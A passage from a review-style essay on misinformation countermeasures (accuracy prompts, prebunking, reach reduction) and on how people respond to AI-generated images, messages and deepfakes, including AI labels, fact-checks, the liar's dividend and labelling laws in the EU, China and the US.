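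Platforms could also reduce the reach of the users who spread most of the misinformation. According to the APA statement, very few users share most of the misinformation on social media, and one of the main ways it goes viral is through celebrities and prominent politicians. If a few accounts produced half of the false posts that people saw, halving those accounts' reach would reduce total exposure to false posts by a quarter. No prompt has achieved a reduction close to that size on a real platform. Ceylan and Wood rate content moderation, which includes removing posts and making users less visible, as one of the few remedies with lasting effects on the spread of misinformation.

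This approach fits Rabb's emphasis on powerful institutions, but it requires someone to decide which accounts are misleading people. If one belongs to an elected politician, a company that limits its reach is interfering in politics, whatever the company's motives. The company also can't stop a television network from broadcasting the same claims.

The effects of teaching people to recognise manipulation may last longer than those of reminding them about accuracy. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) report a field study on Instagram in which the effect of warning users about manipulation techniques lasted five months. But recognising a technique is different from declining to share a post, so researchers can't directly compare those five months with the hour measured on Facebook.

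Lisa Fazio and a large group of researchers compared nine interventions more directly, testing them all, including accuracy prompts, under the same conditions in one American study. Many of the interventions improved both accuracy judgments and sharing decisions, although they were designed to work in different ways. A successful prompt is therefore only modest evidence for the inattention account, since almost anything that makes people more careful for a few minutes might have a similar effect in a survey.

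### Manipulation and institutional causes

Rabb sees nudges as a way for platforms to manipulate users towards the truth. His complaint that researchers overlook powerful institutions also applies to nudges.

The charge of manipulation is stronger for some prompts than for others. In several surveys, the researchers presented the accuracy question as preparation for a different study, so participants didn't know its purpose. But the Facebook adverts openly offered tips for thinking critically before sharing, or encouraged people to "check for accuracy", and still had a small effect, so prompts can work without deceiving anyone. They also leave people to decide what to believe and don't hide any posts, which makes them less intrusive than a ranking algorithm that chooses what users see.

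Lin and Pennycook defend prompts as a way to help people act on their own preference for accuracy. This is convincing for someone who was distracted, but for someone who knowingly shares a rumour to hurt the other party, the prompt is a mild attempt to change their priorities. Targeting prompts at people who have shared misinformation is harder to defend, because the platform must track those people and treat them differently. Lin and Pennycook acknowledge that users may see this as discriminatory.

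Rabb also argues that there is little evidence that nudges work. He fairly cites a review that found mixed results for nudges during the pandemic. He also relies on Benkler, Faris and Roberts's study of the 2016 election, but that study is about who spread disinformation, so it has no bearing on whether accuracy reminders help.

His complaint about institutions is more persuasive. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to prefer a remedy that doesn't reduce sharing of other content. Lin and Pennycook describe this as a practical advantage, since platforms might reject measures that reduce engagement. Ceylan and Wood don't share Rabb's politics of propaganda, but they are also impatient with individual remedies, and they blame researchers for encouraging companies to neglect rewards. But neither they nor Rabb shows that prompts have displaced larger reforms. A government could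 require platforms to release data or change their algorithms and still let them show prompts.

Defenders of prompts reply that a small effect is worth having if prompts are cheap and reach millions of people. The effect may also grow as a post spreads, because each person who decides not to share it keeps it from some of their followers. Suppose each share of a false post leads to 0.9 further shares on average. The total, counting the first, is then 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If prompts cut that average by 4%, to 0.864, the total falls to about 7.4, a reduction of roughly a quarter. But if each share leads to only 0.5 further shares, the same 4% cut lowers the total from 2 to about 1.92, a reduction of only about 4%.

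This calculation assumes that everyone along the chain keeps seeing prompts and responding to them. In the trials, many people never saw one, and users who hadn't recently shared misinformation showed no detectable response. The trials also didn't measure how far the posts later spread, so the larger benefit remains a prediction. If showing the adverts costs a platform very little, even a 3% reduction is probably worthwhile, but it would be a poor reason to postpone action against an account with millions of followers that posts falsehoods every day.

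## How people receive AI-generated content

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or partly with AI. Governments and platforms have responded to it mainly with labels that disclose the use of AI. These labels should help if synthetic content does harm by misleading people about its origin, but they may do little if people know that a picture is fake and like it anyway.

### Recognition, belief and attitudes

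Studies often treat three questions as one: whether people can tell that content is synthetic, whether they believe its claim, and whether it changes their attitudes. The answers can differ. For example, a listener may recognise that a news bulletin has an AI voice and still rightly believe the news. A deepfake is a realistic fake video of someone saying or doing something they never did, and a viewer who disbelieves one may still like the person it shows less afterwards.

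Rationalist researchers focus on whether people recognize AI-generated content and whether they believe it. Sociopolitical theorists would expect such content to work even on people it doesn't deceive, because a picture can express a fear or a loyalty even if no one thinks the scene happened.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reviews research which found that people's ability to recognise deepfakes varies widely with the quality of the video. People also do worse on a small screen, tend to overestimate their skill, and are less likely to spot a deepfake when they agree with what it says.

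Failing to recognise a synthetic image matters most when the image seems to be evidence for a claim. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) took 20 AI images from an online forum and wrote a false headline to match each. They mixed these with 20 real photographs and true headlines about accidents, animals and other non-political subjects. Their 212 American participants rated how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for its headline, and later how much they believed the headline, all on scales from 0 to 10. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in false headlines, and each extra point of evidential strength with 0.29 points more.

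The result for realism is easier to interpret than the result for evidence, because participants rated realism before they saw the headline. Participants who already found a headline believable might have rated its picture as good evidence for that reason.

Participants in Guo and colleagues' study could barely tell true headlines from false ones, with average belief ratings of 4.81 and 4.14. Digital literacy predicted who did better, but cognitive reflection did not. This fits the earlier finding that reflection helps mainly with implausible stories, because a reader who thinks harder about an ordinary accident with a convincing photograph still finds no reason to doubt it. After the researchers told participants which headlines were false, belief in those headlines fell to 2.13, and realistic images did not make the corrections less effective.

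### Labels on images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared process labels, which describe how an image was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. They ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

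Every label reduced belief in the post's claims. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, labeling the image as AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered it by 0.34.

The plain "AI-generated" label, however, had no reliable effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment, whereas "False" and "Manipulated" made people less willing to share it. This is a problem for platforms, because the plain label most resembles what several large companies use. People who would share a picture because it is funny have little reason to stop when they learn that AI made it. A "False" or "Manipulated" label also suggests that sharing the post could embarrass them.

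All the images in these experiments were misleading, so the results can't show how labels affect people's responses to honest uses of AI. That matters because people may take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Altay and Gilardi found that people trusted headlines with an AI label less, even when the headlines were true, partly because they assumed that a machine had written the whole story. Labeling how content was made may therefore make people's judgments of true content worse.

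Labels may also affect how people judge images that don't carry them. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025. Six contained real news photographs and six contained AI images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images, chosen at random, and a third group saw no labels. Participants then said whether each event had taken place.

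On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09. They also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. Most of that increase seems to have come from real photographs (0.024), while the increase for unlabelled AI images was smaller (0.011) and not statistically reliable. The study was too small to show that the two kinds of image differed, but if they do, the side effect is partly welcome, since people ought to believe real photographs.

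If the boost for unlabelled AI images really were 0.019, a platform would have to label more than about 17% of its AI images to lower average belief in them (0.019 / (0.019 + 0.091)). The true threshold is probably lower, because people would seldom see a label on a platform that rarely used one.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels, and suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful. A simpler explanation is that the text under both labels said that AI had generated the media, which was the most useful information available for deciding whether a pictured event took place.

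### Labels on arguments

An AI label is much less directly relevant to an argument than to a photograph. A photograph is evidence because a camera was there, so learning that there was no camera removes most of its value as evidence. The quality of an argument for a policy depends on its reasons, regardless of who or what produced them.

This may explain the results in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants who saw an authorship label, 92%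 believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share.

The sample was large enough to rule out a big effect of the label. The confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label ran from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label probably removed no more than about 18% of the persuasive effect. Of the participants who saw no label, 31% guessed that AI had written the message, which would have made the label's effect smaller.

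Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that did not divide the parties and corrected factual errors in the messages, so participants had good reason to be persuaded and little reason to protect a group. The results don't establish whether people also ignore AI labels on false claims or on issues such as abortion. ChatGPT did become less persuasive when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants that it favoured the other party, so people may care more about whose side an AI is on than about the fact that it is an AI.

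### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A video of a confession is evidence of guilt only if the person really confessed, so a warning that the video is fake should remove its effect. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this with their own videos, which no participant could have seen before. In two experiments, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Participants rated whether he was guilty from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

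The second experiment, with 275 Americans, compared the deepfake with a real recording of an actor reading the same script.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after deepfake | Guilt rating after real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group heard background noise instead of the confession and gave an average rating of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and said they thought the video was fake. More than half of them still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it, compared with 12% of the control group.

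The third experiment used a deepfake in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Of the 50 British participants whom the researchers warned, 56% still believed the confession because of the video, compared with 88% of those who watched it without a warning.

The fictional setting makes these results harder to interpret. Participants had to decide whether an invented man was guilty, and their only information about the alleged crime was a video that was fake within the story. Some may have assumed they should play along, as a film audience accepts that a character is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though no participant mentioned it in their written explanation.

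Related experiments in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a deepfake of a witness accusing someone else. The warning again only partly reduced the video's effect. Undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective, and in one experiment the warning reduced guilt ratings more when the witness seemed highly credible.

Deepfakes of real politicians provide a more natural test. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, studied more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults over a week in 2021. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes the experiments. Americans saw a deepfake of the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the US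 Capitol, and Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

Most people found the AI-generated videos of Pelosi and Buma much less believable than real speeches, but they still thought less of both politicians after watching. A fact-check made them believe the footage even less but did nothing to restore either politician's reputation. Advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. The videos did not change broader political opinions. For example, Americans who watched the Pelosi clip were no more sympathetic to the riot.

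Other research is more encouraging about fact-checks. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fake evidence of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal involving an innocent politician. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing, but a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it.

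The content of the fact-checks might explain the difference. According to Petrova, the American and Dutch corrections refuted the statements in the videos point by point. A viewer could learn from such a correction that a remark about immigrants was wrong and still hold it against the politician who seemed to make it. To clear Buma's name, a fact-check would have to emphasize that he never made the remark.

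### Identity, memory or doubt?

A video that people reject might still harm its target for several reasons, which lead to different predictions.

| Why the harm might persist | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Viewers suspect that the video is real after all | No harm among people who are certain it is fake |
| Viewers forget the warning or fail to apply it | Lasting harm, and less of it if they learn who made the video and why |
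| The video leaves an unpleasant feeling about the target | Immediate harm that fades, even when viewers remember the warning |
| Viewers want to think badly of the other side | Most harm among the target's opponents |

Doubt about the warning could explain much of the video's remaining influence. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Carter is guilty, and after the warning still gives the video a 30% chance of being real. If a real confession would prove his guilt, she should put the chance that he is guilty at 65% (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5), so "maybe yes" would be a reasonable answer. Clark and Lewandowsky seem to have counted some people who said only that the video was "maybe" fake as having accepted the warning.

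The same reasoning can explain a strange result in *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 Americans and Dutch people. Participants found deepfakes of a Democratic politician less credible when the content was implausible, but the implausible ones did more damage. A viewer might give a mild remark a 60% chance of being genuine and, if she were sure it was, lower her opinion of the speaker by five points. Given her doubt, she should lower it by three. If she gives an outrageous remark only a 20% chance, but would lower her opinion by 30 points if she were sure it was genuine, she should lower it by six.

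Doubt explains the fact-check result less well. A correction that reduces belief in the video should also reduce some of the dislike it caused, but in the American and Dutch study it apparently reduced none. Participants' dislike had largely faded by the end of the week, which suggests a passing feeling more than a lasting conclusion. Americans who watched the Pelosi video twice also liked her less than those who watched it once, but did not find it more believable. Harris argued that disinformation can create associations without creating beliefs, and conceded that there was little evidence for this. These findings are some of the better evidence, though they also suggest that such associations may not last.

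If a bad feeling comes from seeing and hearing the target, text should do less harm than video. Dan's finding that text-only fakes caused no substantial damage supports this. But PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports an Irish study in which deepfakes may have been no more effective than text, so it is uncertain whether video is more effective.

Group identity explains these results least well. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants had no loyalty to characters they had just met. In the American and Dutch study, the politicians' own supporters changed their minds most, but if people were driven by a wish to think badly of the other side, opponents should have changed more. This comparison isn't decisive, because opponents already rated the politicians so low that their ratings had little room to fall. The videos also showed Pelosi and Buma betraying their supporters'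 values, and a deepfake of them insulting the other party might have produced a different pattern.

Ordinary doubt, memory and feeling can therefore explain most of what these experiments found, but the results still count against the classical account. Participants judged the videos fairly accurately, yet thought less of the target anyway. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* found that more reflective people rated deepfakes as less credible, but the most damaging deepfakes were also the least credible.

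### Synthetic images in real feeds

After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, a picture of a crying child holding a puppy in a boat received millions of views on X. Many Republicans used it to attack the Biden administration's response. Michigan Public's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* reports that users identified the picture as probably AI-generated. Senator Mike Lee deleted his post after a Community Note appeared. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept hers and wrote, "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter." She called the image "emblematic" of the pain people were going through.

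A process label could not have changed Kremer's mind, because she had already accepted that the picture might be fake. She was using it to illustrate something she believed, as a sociopolitical theorist would expect. Her defence is partly reasonable, since the hurricane did cause great suffering, but an illustration isn't evidence that the government had neglected anyone. Lee belonged to the same party and shared the same picture, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain why Lee deleted it and Kremer did not.

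Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Synthetic Politics* that about 12% of the images in X posts about that election were AI-generated, and that roughly 10% of the users who shared AI-generated images shared 80% of them. The most influential sharers leaned right, were more likely to pay for X's premium service, and showed signs of automation. Their AI images drew more positive and less toxic replies than their other images.

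The 12% figure is probably too high. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated, and its accuracy on a test set was 0.96. If it misclassified AI and ordinary images equally often, it would have wrongly flagged 4% of the ordinary ones. The true share would then be about 9%, and roughly three in ten flagged images would not be AI-generated. The test set contained equal numbers of AI and ordinary images from art forums and image collections, which may be easier to classify than election memes.

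Friendly replies suggest that many people enjoyed the images and did not feel cheated, although an account's followers may like whatever it posts. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Meme Is the Message*, analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the same election and found that meme format predicted likes and comments better than the use of AI did, while AI memes did especially well. Democratic-leaning users more often used AI to praise their own side, and Republican-leaning users more often used it to attack the other. Group loyalty is therefore easier to see in what people post than in how they respond to a deepfake in an experiment.

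Most political deepfakes are not meant to deceive, according to an analysis of a database at Purdue University described in Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*. Many are satire, and many are meant to make a candidate look good. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) similarly argues that security researchers should distinguish deepfakes from promotional and obvious uses of AI. It also finds that propagandists benefit from AI in less visible ways, such as translating their messages and evading detection.

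But some fakes do depend on deception. The Week's *Believe it when AI see it* reports that just before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a doctored video appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Connolly won, but a supporter who believed the video would have had no reason to vote. Nobody could defend the video as expressing a deeper truth. All that mattered was whether it was real, and a prompt, prominent label would have told viewers that it wasn't.

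### Dismissing real footage as fake

As AI fakes improve, someone caught on camera can more easily claim that the recording is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit.

When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the real recording of John Carter as a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of it fell from 90% to 66%. The false label had little effect on the real video of the vegan influencer, where the share fell from 83% to 79%. The general warning that deepfakes exist also lowered guilt ratings for the real recording of Carter, without making people more likely to call it fake. For this reason the researchers advise against general warnings.

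A label on a video also sounds more neutral than a denial from the person it shows. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested denials by politicians in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians kept more support after a scandal if they called the story misinformation, but this worked hardly at all when the scandal was on video rather than in a written report. Such denials may work better against video as convincing fakes become more common.

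Even a careful viewer who knows that many videos of a certain kind are fake should give all of them less weight, including the real ones. Partisans could apply that doubt selectively, accepting "it's AI" as an excuse for their own side while believing similar footage of the other. The research on acceptance thresholds suggests that they would, but neither set of experiments was designed to test this.

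### Labelling laws

Lawmakers have mostly chosen process labels. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires organisations that publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, and requires AI companies to mark their systems' output. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026) and *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* instead gives 2 December as the start date for marking AI output. The later date probably reflects extra time for systems already on the market, under simplification measures described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Companies that break the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

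The Act's duties don't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so an anonymous supporter who makes a deepfake picture for fun may not have to label it.

China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, are broader. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the rules require all AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. The rules also penalise people who remove labels or mark human-made content as AI-generated, which could discourage some false claims that real footage is fake.

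The United States has no general federal labelling law for AI-generated content. President Biden's 2023 executive order promoted watermarks, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. California passed an AI Transparency Act in 2024 that requires clear disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio.

### Better labels and better studies

Provenance tools attach a record to a file showing which camera or program produced it and any later edits. Their greatest value may be in proving that real footage is real, which labels on fakes can't do. Earlier research on fact-checking also suggests that marking true content is useful. When Pennycook and colleagues marked some true headlines as verified, readers no longer found headlines more believable just because they lacked a warning.

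The entries below are inferences from each account.

| | Rationalist account | Sociopolitical account |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Say whether the content is misleading as well as how somebody made it | Expect little effect on images that people share to express a view |
| Provenance tools | Help people tell recordings from fakes | Help only those who trust whoever runs the system |
| What to measure | Recognition and belief, for both true and false content | Attitudes, trust and sharing, for both supporters and opponents |

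Neither labels nor provenance records can deal with content that is true but misleading, such as a real photograph of the flood with an unfair caption.

Researchers could learn more by pairing both true and false claims with both AI-generated and human-made images. That would show whether an AI label improves people's judgments or only makes them doubt everything made with AI.

To find out why deepfakes do harm even when people know they are fake, researchers could invent a politician and randomly tell participants that he belongs to their own party or to the other one. Participants would have no prior opinion of him, so the opposing party's ratings of him would have more room to fall than its ratings of Pelosi did. Participants would watch a damaging deepfake or read its transcript, and half would then learn that it was fake, who had made it and why. The researchers would ask what participants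 believed and how they felt about him, both immediately and a month later. The answers would show whether the harm came from doubt, forgetting, a passing feeling or party loyalty. No real person's reputation would suffer, and the researchers could tell everyone at the end that the politician did not exist.
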